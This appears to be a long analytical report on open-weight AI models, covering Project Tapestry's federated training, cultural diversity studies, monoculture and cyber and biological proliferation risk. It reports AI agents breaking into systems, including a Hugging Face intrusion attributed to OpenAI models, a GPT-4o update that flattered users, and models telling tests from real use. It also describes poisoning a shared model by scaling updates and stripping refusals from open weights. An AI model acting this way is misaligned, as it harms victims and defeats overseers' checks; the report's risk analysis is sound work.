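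Milestone Zero has no row in the table because the AI Alliance's project page gives no model size, token count or cost. It also tested something different from the volunteer runs. Pluralis-8B's contributors pooled chips to train on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages, while Tapestry's partners want to pool data that they can't show one another. The volunteer runs offer little evidence on whether that works.

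### National models

Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India have each funded their own open models. A country that works alone avoids the trouble of merging but pays the full *B*.

Apertus is the most open of the three, and its group used by far the most training computation of any in the table. Antoine Bosselut, who works on Apertus, told the Paris workshop that a coalition needs a clear purpose beyond producing another model, and that it should build data and testing systems it can reuse for its second and third models.

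K2 comes from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Hector Liu, who presented it in Paris, stressed that developers should be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training text, in case a government later wants to remove the influence of some of it. He also offered K2's next series as a possible reference point for Tapestry.

BharatGen has the clearest cost figure. India's government awarded it ₹988 crore ($112 million) for models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. Analytics India Magazine reported that it had also secured 13,640 H100 chips. The largest planned model would be more than 300 times the size of Param-1, an early bilingual release with 2.9 billion parameters.

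The June block on Anthropic's models strengthened the case for such projects in India. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's director, told the science magazine Shaastra that a country must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values added after training. His list leaves out the chips, which are American designs subject to American export rules. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the cases of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China.

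### Who pays and who decides

At the Paris workshop, Annunziata named data, computing power, funding, and people and governance as the project's four obstacles. Tapestry's roadmap includes a frontier-scale training run in summer 2027 or later, if the project reaches thresholds for computing power, data and capital.

A shared open model also invites free riding, because any country may use the finished base model whether or not it helped pay for it. Tapestry offers contributors some rewards that outsiders don't get, such as a say in governance and a base model trained partly on their own kind of data. A finance ministry is unlikely to find these worth a hundred million dollars.

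The project's designers worry most about capture, meaning that one member takes control or changes the terms. "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you," Nguyen said in Paris. The design protects members fairly well against this, because each keeps its own data and machines and a full copy of the latest model. But a member that leaves can't count on getting the next version, and its copy will become outdated.

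A board of representatives from the major contributing organisations will control the next version. This may be the only way to attract large contributions, but it gives the richest members the most power. The same problem arises when members' changes to the model are averaged. Counting every member equally lets a small university change the model as much as BharatGen does, while weighting by the amount of data lets the biggest archive dominate. The training group lists how to weight the changes among its open questions.

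### Poisoned contributions

A member could send in a change that damages or slants the model, and averaging alone is a weak defence. With ten members, the coordinator divides each change by ten, so a dishonest member can multiply its change by ten and push the shared model as far as it likes.

Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small prototype, accepts a change to the shared model only if it meets a minimum quality and stays within a cap meant to stop any single member from dominating. A cap on the size of a change would prevent a member from multiplying its change to outweigh the others, and a quality test should catch crude sabotage. Neither is likely to stop a political slant, since a model can produce text that favors a government and still score well on mathematics and grammar.

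The slant may be unintentional. A state that trains honestly on its own newspapers will push the shared model towards their views, and the other members can't read the training text to check for slant. Covenant-72B used a scheme that rewards participants for useful work and discourages cheating, but such a scheme has to score contributions, and Tapestry is designed for members who disagree about what a good answer looks like.

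Tapestry also plans to keep a history of all contributions so it can undo one later. This works well if somebody notices a bad contribution immediately. After several more rounds, other sites have trained on top of it, and subtracting it leaves its indirect effects in place. A thorough repair means going back to the version before the bad contribution and rerunning every later round.

### Private data that leaks through the weights

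A site that keeps its data local can still reveal some of it through the model updates it sends back, because those updates depend on the training data and models sometimes memorise passages word for word. Tapestry's reference document cites work from 2019 and 2020 in which researchers reconstructed training examples from single-step gradients. It argues that an update built up over hundreds of steps is safer because it dilutes the signal from any one example. That is plausible for a sentence that appears once, but less so for a patient's name that recurs in thousands of records.

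Merging more often, which Milestone Zero favours, would weaken this dilution. Open release adds another risk, because anyone can query the finished model for as long as they like.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site assigns this problem to a working group on security and privacy, whose tools include differential privacy and secure aggregation. In differential privacy, the trainer limits how much any one example can move the weights and adds random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. In secure aggregation, the sites scramble their changes to the weights so that the coordinator learns only the total.

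Secure aggregation makes it harder to defend against poisoning, because a coordinator that sees only the total can't easily inspect one member's change, reject it or undo it later. Tapestry's plans include both secure aggregation and review of individual changes. It will probably have to choose between them for each kind of data, or find trusted hardware or a mathematical proof that allows both.

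### Whether a frontier-scale run is credible

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the leading models. The computing power used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years. But the two 2026 runs in the table are no larger than the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier ones. Epoch AI thinks a frontier-scale run over the internet is technically feasible, but that the organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

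Its estimate is for networks of volunteers and small companies, and Tapestry could do better because its members include governments. If BharatGen ran all 13,640 of its H100s for 100 days at 30 percent of their top speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times the total for Apertus. The largest data centres in late 2025 each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, 22 times as many as BharatGen. Tapestry would need between 40 and 50 members of BharatGen's size to match one of these data centres, because training across separate sites is less efficient. At BharatGen's price, their chips would cost around $5 billion.

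A group of rich governments could raise $5 billion, but Tapestry has only one member on that scale, and the target keeps changing. Large developers can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a single training run across a dozen sites, drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The developer would own all the machines and face none of the disputes over data and voting.

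Regulators can now spot large training runs fairly easily because the chips sit in a few big buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that spreading training across many sites would make this harder. Tapestry would worry regulators less than an anonymous network because its members would be known institutions, but its code is open to everyone.

Tapestry's members could instead take the best open-weight model available and jointly continue training it on data that no company has. This would need a small fraction of the computing power, and the model would start only about three months behind the leading closed models. The workshop report says there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", and this is the only way the consortium is likely to get near that standard by 2027. However, Tapestry would then rely on Moonshot, Alibaba or Amazon to release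 the next model it builds on.

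## Checking whether open models produce assistants that differ

Even if open models stay close to the best closed ones, step 4 of LeCun's argument also requires that the assistants people build on them differ. In the AI Alliance's announcement of Project Tapestry, LeCun said that base models must be open to "enable sovereignty and cultural diversity". Openness lets developers make a different assistant. Developers in India built on open models, and most of the resulting models use Indian languages but give much the same answers as American ones.

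### Many products, different answers and actual use

"Diversity" can mean that many products exist, that they give different answers, or that people use different ones. Counting products is easy, and Qwen alone has a large number of derivatives. To compare answers, researchers ask many models the same questions and compare the replies with each other or with surveys of a population. Measuring use requires traffic or download data, which usually show a few products far ahead of the rest.

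Rao's quadratic entropy, a formula from ecology, combines all three:

*Q* = Σ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of people who use assistant *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is how often assistants *i* and *j* give different answers. *Q* is then the chance that two people picked at random get different answers to the same question.

Suppose half of all people use one assistant, half use another, and the two disagree on 20 percent of questions. *Q* is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. Adding a third assistant that disagrees with both on 60 percent of questions raises *Q* to 11 percent, even if it has only 1 percent of users. Splitting the first assistant's users among a thousand relabelled copies of it doesn't raise *Q*.

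### Indian models with American answers

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models made for India with six global ones. Several of the Indian models are fine-tuned versions of open-weight global models, so the study tests step 4 quite directly. It used four sets of questions:

- ten from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in one's life, which place countries and models on a two-dimensional map of values
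- 94 from Pew's international surveys, on which Indians and Americans tend to disagree
- 66 about customs, 46 of them Indian
- 78 short scenarios about etiquette, 29 of them set in India, such as whether a dinner guest may eat with the left hand.

When the researchers asked the questions plainly in English, every Indian model was further from India on the values map than the United States is.

For the Pew questions, the researchers scored each model's lean:

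lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity of India to US)

The scale runs from −1 for fully American answers to +1 for fully Indian ones. No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the strongest Indian model, scored about −0.22, which is closer to the American end than the Mistral model its makers started from.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Fifty-three percent of Indians called it somewhat or very good, and 17 percent called it very bad, compared with 63 percent of Americans who called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, so it was more one-sided than either country. Matching national opinion is also a questionable goal, since few people would want an assistant to recommend military rule just because half the population likes it.

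The table compares each Indian model with the global model it was built on, by the share of customs questions each answered correctly. The difference shows what local training added.

| Global model | Indian model | Indian customs | American customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
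| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

With 46 Indian questions, a change of two or three points amounts to about one question. Local training therefore seems to have added almost nothing and sometimes to have done damage. Sarvam-M's score on Indian etiquette fell from 61 to 35 percent when the question named only the country.

Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. On food and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M it was helping an Indian user made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still used clichés such as "vibrant and joyful".

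Apart from GPT-4o, the models in the study were small (7 to 24 billion parameters), and most are old by the standards of late 2026. The study also covers only one country, which it treats as a single culture. There is a little evidence from elsewhere. In an interview for FutureCIO's *Tapestry, a potential solution to build culturally-diverse open models for APAC* (2026), Red Hat's technology chief, Vincent Caldeira, cited a study in which most models clustered around North American values, but gave too little detail to judge it.

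The most likely cause is the training data. Most of the Indian models learned to follow instructions from examples their makers had translated from English, or from local collections that were tiny compared with the original training text. Cohere (2026), a Canadian AI company, found that the text used to train base models has a larger share of cultural content than any of the datasets it examined for later training, which concentrate on subjects such as mathematics and code.

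If a model's culture comes mainly from its original training, the cost argument for openness is weaker. A round of fine-tuning, at cost *f*, is enough to change the language or tone, but changing the outlook may require much of the base model's cost *B*. This would support Tapestry's plan to involve many countries in training the base model.

### Tapestry's test of cultural training

Project Tapestry has tested whether further training on culturally rich text can change a model's outlook. In September 2026, the AI Alliance reported under "What didn't work" on the project's page that such training changed a model's answers to values surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

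The finding seems to come from *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, an experiment that a developer known as jneums (2026) posted to the project's code repository in June. One copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles about law, religion, family, civic life and ethics. To separate the effect of the values from the effect of the language, another copy was trained on a similar amount of Arabic text about neutral subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. Each copy then answered the ten survey questions in Arabic and wrote freely about what it would do in everyday situations.

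The final test repeated this with four samples of articles. On a map whose axes run from −1 to 1, the values-trained copy moved 0.051 further towards Egypt than the neutral copy, with a standard deviation of 0.017 across the samples. Compared with the original model, it moved only 0.039, short of the 0.05 minimum jneums had set in advance for success. Egypt lies about 0.95 from the centre of the map, so the change was slight. The effect disappeared when jneums started from the version of Qwen3-4B already tuned to follow instructions, the kind people use as an assistant.

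The results on behaviour were mixed. In one run no copy changed its free-form answers, and in another the values-trained copy moved 0.067 towards Egypt. An early survey result looked overwhelming but disappeared when jneums used a newly downloaded set of articles, so a single success at cultural tuning is weak evidence until someone repeats it with different text.

In several runs, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian moved its survey answers at least as far as training did. This counts against the case for openness, because anyone can give a closed model the same instruction.

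### How alike different models' answers are

Models from widely different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. The similarity between a single model's answers to the same request usually exceeded 0.8, so switching to another assistant brings only a little more variety than asking the same one again.

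*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers need a better comparison. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, so 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Between 20 and 32 percent of the same-request pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the same-request pairs in one of the Hivemind tests. Some excess similarity remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

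When the critics asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers still used a river. People might be just as predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to find out, but they suspected that AI had written most of them. Some evidence comes from other creative tasks, where Wenger and Kenett found models' answers much more alike than people's, according to Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

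Kim and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring meaning by using multiple-choice tests. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the agreement, since accurate models would all choose the right answer to those questions and be marked wrong.

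Other tests found the same pattern:

- The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Some of the forecasts may have benefited from answers already in the training data.
- Four models knew different writing systems well but misjudged the same features of the world's scripts, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports.
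- When 27 models judged whether an AI agent had completed computer tasks, *OSReward* (2026) found agreement of 0.731 within a model family and 0.709 across families, on a scale where 0 is chance.

Better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for company and architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the trend stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Two of LeCun's requirements are therefore hard to meet together, because an open model that catches up with the closed ones will probably also answer more like them.

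### Whether open models differ more than closed ones

No study here settles this question, but three give some indication.

Kim and colleagues' second leaderboard covered 349 open models, which chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. The 60 percent figure comes from a leaderboard that includes many closed models. The fair comparison is the share of possible agreement beyond chance:

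(0.423 − 0.127) / (1 − 0.127) ≈ 0.34

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40

The open models were slightly less alike. But weaker models make less similar mistakes, so a leaderboard with many weak open models would give this result even if openness made no difference.

In the Hivemind study, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 to a closed Qwen model and 0.81 to GPT-4o, so its open weights and country of origin did little to set it apart.

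*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-care decisions, found instead that four of its five open-weight models clustered together. GLM-5.1 gave the same verdict as Qwen 3.6-Plus about 80 percent of the time, as often as it matched its predecessor, GLM-5. The clustered models were more cautious than the boldest closed models, and their rate of serious failures was 4 to 8 percent, compared with about 21 percent for those closed models. The study counts Qwen 3.6-Plus as open-weight, although Alibaba has not released its weights, so the cluster may reflect shared habits among Chinese developers more than openness.

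A doctor would still get a more useful second opinion by consulting one model from each cluster than by consulting two from the same cluster. Even open models that resemble each other can therefore add variety to a market of closed ones.

### What happens when assistants share their errors

In a monoculture, many products use the same model and share its errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one after the other, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

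Suppose two firms are each hiring one person from the same three applicants, two good and one bad. A human recruiter ranks the bad one first 20 percent of the time and second 30 percent. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking the bad one first only 10 percent of the time and second 40 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, so the bad applicant gets a job 50 percent of the time.

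With independent recruiters, the first firm hires the bad applicant 20 percent of the time. Otherwise it takes a good one, and the second recruiter then prefers the bad applicant to the remaining good one 35 percent of the time (20 percent plus half of 30). The total is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.48

The two recruiters make slightly fewer bad hires in total than a shared algorithm would, because the second recruiter judges candidates independently. But each firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off than if both had kept their recruiters.

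The loss in this example is only two percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on such losses in another model of hiring and concluded that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But an average can hide what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Presumably any sensible employer would have rejected some of them.

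Monoculture makes a second opinion less useful to people who look things up. Suppose ten assistants each answer 10 percent of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong together on about one question in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). If they instead share a base model and all inherit its errors on 8 percent of questions, all ten are wrong together at least 8 percent of the time, even though each is as accurate as before.

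If the assistants' errors were independent, someone who asked three of them a yes-or-no question and took the majority answer would be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Because they share a base model, the figure is 8.1 percent, hardly better than asking one assistant.

Tapestry's slogan, "One base model, many owners", describes this arrangement. Each member could control its own assistant and still pass on the base model's mistakes. A political slant in the base model would spread too, and it would be harder to notice because all the assistants would seem to confirm it.

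But the arithmetic exaggerates what Tapestry would lose, because separately trained models are already far from independent. In Kim and colleagues' data, the average pair of models on the smaller leaderboard chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while two closely related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. Tapestry's members would probably fall between those figures, since they would be trying to make their models differ.

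A shared base also has the advantage that a correction to it can reach every member. The consortium could keep that advantage and reduce the risk by maintaining two base models trained on different text, but this would cost roughly 2*B*, and the consortium has not yet paid for one base model.

### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning probably works best for removing refusals. A base model that has read much of the web may know about the Tiananmen Square killings even if later training taught it not to discuss them, in which case a developer only has to undo that training. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had further trained to answer questions on subjects Beijing censors. Linford (2026) reports in *AI backdoors meet their match as agents read inside models* that the company Hirundo reduced a China-related bias in 17 AI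 filters. That is a narrower task than changing an assistant's answers on every subject.

Outsiders can make such repairs only because they have the weights, and only when somebody knows what to look for. A developer can list banned subjects and test whether the model refuses to discuss each one, but this won't reveal a viewpoint missing from the training text, because the omission doesn't cause a refusal.

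Developers have also successfully adapted open models to particular languages. In *Nanda Family*, Singh, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe two Hindi models they built on Meta's Llama. They added Hindi words and word pieces to the vocabulary, which cut the number of tokens per Hindi word from 2.61 to 1.19, so Hindi text takes much less computation to process. Then they added new layers and trained the models on 65 billion tokens of Hindi, mixed with English.

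The larger Nanda model scored 46.8 on the team's own Hindi summarisation test, compared with 37.1 for the instruction-tuned Llama of the same generation, but it averaged lower on Hindi multiple-choice tests, at 44.5 compared with 48.0. Hindi speakers who want a document summarised get a real improvement, and the team needed no permission beyond Llama's licence to make it. Better summaries do not imply different opinions, however, and the smaller Nanda model was among those whose answers leaned towards American opinion in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

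Changing an assistant's values may require collecting people's preferences differently. The usual method pools all the ratings, so if 60 percent of raters prefer one answer and 40 percent another, the model learns to give everyone the first. A developer could instead train a separate rating model for each group and use it to tune that group's assistant. Agarwal and colleagues describe three goals for models that serve people who disagree: set out the range of views in each answer, let users choose a viewpoint, or give each view in proportion to the share of the population that holds it.

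Jiang and colleagues' data suggest why pooling fails. They had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and found that existing rating models matched human judgements less well where people's tastes differed. Group-specific training would address this directly, but it would still have to change how an assistant behaves in ordinary conversation, and Tapestry's cultural training did not change that significantly.

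### Whether people would choose different assistants

People's tastes clearly vary, as the 25 raters often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. It is less clear that people choose an assistant for its outlook. Of the leading assistants, Grok has the most openly political owner, yet it draws only a small share of visits. Price, quality and defaults probably matter more to most users, and a locally made assistant that is worse at everyday tasks will struggle even if it understands local customs well.

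People may also reward an assistant for agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A developer who fine-tunes an open model for a party's supporters still has a strong incentive to give them answers they like.

*Q* would then rise because supporters of different parties would get different answers, but the division that Fridman fears would also grow. Someone who wants to hear several sides may do better with a single assistant that sets out the disagreement, which a closed model can do as well as an open one.

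## Assessing whether open release spreads dangerous capabilities

Step 5 of LeCun's argument is that control by a few firms is more dangerous than open release, whose risks he calls overstated. His critics worry about proliferation risk, the chance that release gives a dangerous capability to people who could not otherwise get it. Proliferation has begun to cause harm through cyberattacks, though ordinary security would prevent most of it. In biology, nobody has shown that an open model made an attack possible, but the tests so far are too weak to rule out a rare catastrophe.

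### What critics of open release fear

A developer that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why release ends this control. Copies spread beyond the developer's reach, people run them in private, and anyone who has the weights can switch off the filters around a model or train away its refusals. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, the way it could withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

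Developers do train open models to refuse. Reflection, an American company, states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. But that figure describes Beam as Reflection released it, not a copy that somebody has altered. Researchers are looking for protections that survive alteration, and Bengio and colleagues described these as immature in November 2025. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the following summer that safeguards on two leading open models hardly slowed them down, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

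People who share these worries disagree about how serious they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, is the harshest critic. He has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Bengio is more guarded. In a paper with Casper and others, he credits open models with widening research and decentralising power, and asks for better safeguards.

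Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, and Hinton was a senior adviser to it. The report contains no policy recommendations, so its long list of contributors isn't evidence that a hundred experts oppose open release.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that he regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and opposes banning open models as a category. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, but he worries more that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains from doubts about open ones.

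### How to estimate the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. They propose six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open models.
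3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step is a subtraction. If people make *a* attempts, a fraction *p* succeed and each success does harm *h*, the expected harm is

*H* = *a* × *p* × *h*

and the marginal risk is *H* with the release minus *H* without it. A release can raise any of the three numbers. It might tempt more people to try, help more of them succeed or make each success worse.

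Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They added that these studies were insufficient on their own to show an added risk, though not necessarily wrong. They did find a considerable added risk for one harm, fake sexual pictures of real people. People had used open image generators to make large numbers of these pictures, and non-experts found this much easier than using older software. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making AI images of child sexual abuse. LeCun's word "overstated" doesn't fit these harms, though they come from image generators rather than the language models behind assistants.

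The procedure can't settle step 5 on its own because it leaves out the benefits of release. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Working through cyberattacks

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to the use of AI to find software flaws and judged the added risk low. The table compares their analysis with the evidence from late 2026.

| Step | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
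|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states use AI to find flaws | The same people use AI agents that find a weakness and then break in |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws | Attackers also have illegally resold access to closed models |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Much the same, but many organisations still neglect the basics |
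| Added risk | No known malicious success with an open model | British officials link a rise in attacks partly to open models |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems | Basic security stops nearly all the attacks, but automatic defence is immature |
| Uncertainty | Whether defenders would keep their better access to tools | What share of the attacks relied on open models |

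The late-2026 evidence comes mainly from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers use programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in, which security testers wrote to find weaknesses before criminals did. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to the wide availability of these programs, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Artex, one of these programs, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

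The NCSC also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An agent might find in minutes a forgotten password key that a human attacker would have missed for years. LeCun could fairly cite the NCSC's statement as support, since the models are not inventing new forms of attack.

But an attack doesn't have to be new to add to the harm. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, 1 percent succeed and each success costs the victim £100,000:

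1,000 × 0.01 × £100,000 = £1 million

If cheap agents let attackers make 3,000 attempts, the harm triples from £1 million to £3 million, even though every attack is of a familiar kind. If the victims then improve their security until only 0.2 percent of attempts succeed, the harm drops to £600,000, which is less than the original £1 million. The NCSC's advice could cancel out the added risk, but only for organisations that follow it, and many have ignored the same advice for years.

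AISI's tests suggest how much cheaper attempted attacks have become. An attempt on one of its simulated networks, limited to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Claude, 21 with GLM or 840 with DeepSeek. Even if DeepSeek's August price rise multiplied the whole cost of an attempt by 4.6, $1,000 would still cover about 180. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network than the others, but an attacker looking for any poorly defended company may prefer many weak attempts to a few strong ones.

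Open models have also become more skilled. In July 2026, Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3 just before Moonshot released its weights. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), checks whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

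Its successor did much better on a different kind of test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither completed the hardest of AISI's networks. But K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level, so companies with mediocre security can no longer assume that only a few closed models could breach their networks.

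Nobody has worked out how much of the autumn's rise in attacks is due to open models, and the public evidence isn't enough to estimate it. The NCSC names open models alongside resold access to closed ones, which some attackers would have used if open models had been unavailable. Open models probably account for part of the rise, because they are cheap and nobody can ban their users.

### Working through biological weapons

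A useful description of the biological threat must specify the attacker, since a test on novices reveals little about a state laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Some developers make a simpler distinction between people with basic training who want a known weapon and experts who want a new one. *BioTIER* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help the less skilled group. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the threshold for helping experts.

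The existing risk includes what people can learn without AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access to information about biological weapons than the internet did. They also think information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to make the weapon and use it. Defences at those later stages, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, work regardless of which model the attacker used.

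The best-known evidence on added risk comes from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone deliberately altered it. One test covered troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists usually learn in the laboratory. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that two open models already available, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that release could add some biological capability, but judged the addition marginal and released the model.

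The result was reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about open models as a group. Withholding gpt-oss would have achieved little because two rival models were already public. But by the summer of 2025, anyone could download a model that came close to experts on a written test of practical know-how. A written test is still much easier than laboratory work, where a novice may not notice that something has gone wrong.

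There is no clear evidence of harm from newer models either. Reflection also ran a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack, and found no material help from either Beam or Kimi K3. This result supports LeCun's position only moderately, because planning is one stage of an attack and a small trial can detect only a large effect.

These results are hard to reconcile with how closed developers behave. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Open models have since overtaken those models on general tests, and any safeguards they have can be removed. The companies may have been more cautious than necessary, people may now be able to download the kind of help those companies feared, or open models may lag further in biology than in general ability.

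More testing may not settle the matter. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that the available tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

Rare disasters are also beyond the reach of any trial. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The added expected harm is

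10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 deaths a year

These invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. No experiment with a few dozen volunteers could detect such a change, so a study could find "no material uplift" even if the change were real.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Many technology companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones. They claimed, among other things, that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that an American ban would leave the models available to everybody else, including attackers abroad.

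Their best example came from a break-in at Hugging Face that month. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got into part of the company's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because real attack commands look the same whether a criminal or an investigator sends them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines, so none of the passwords and keys in the log left its systems. The analysis took hours, whereas such a job usually takes days.

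OpenAI announced that two of its closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had broken into Hugging Face (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). An open model helped repair the damage.

This is only one case, and Hugging Face has far more AI expertise and computing power than most victims. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. A provider could also have solved the problem by offering verified investigators a less restricted service.

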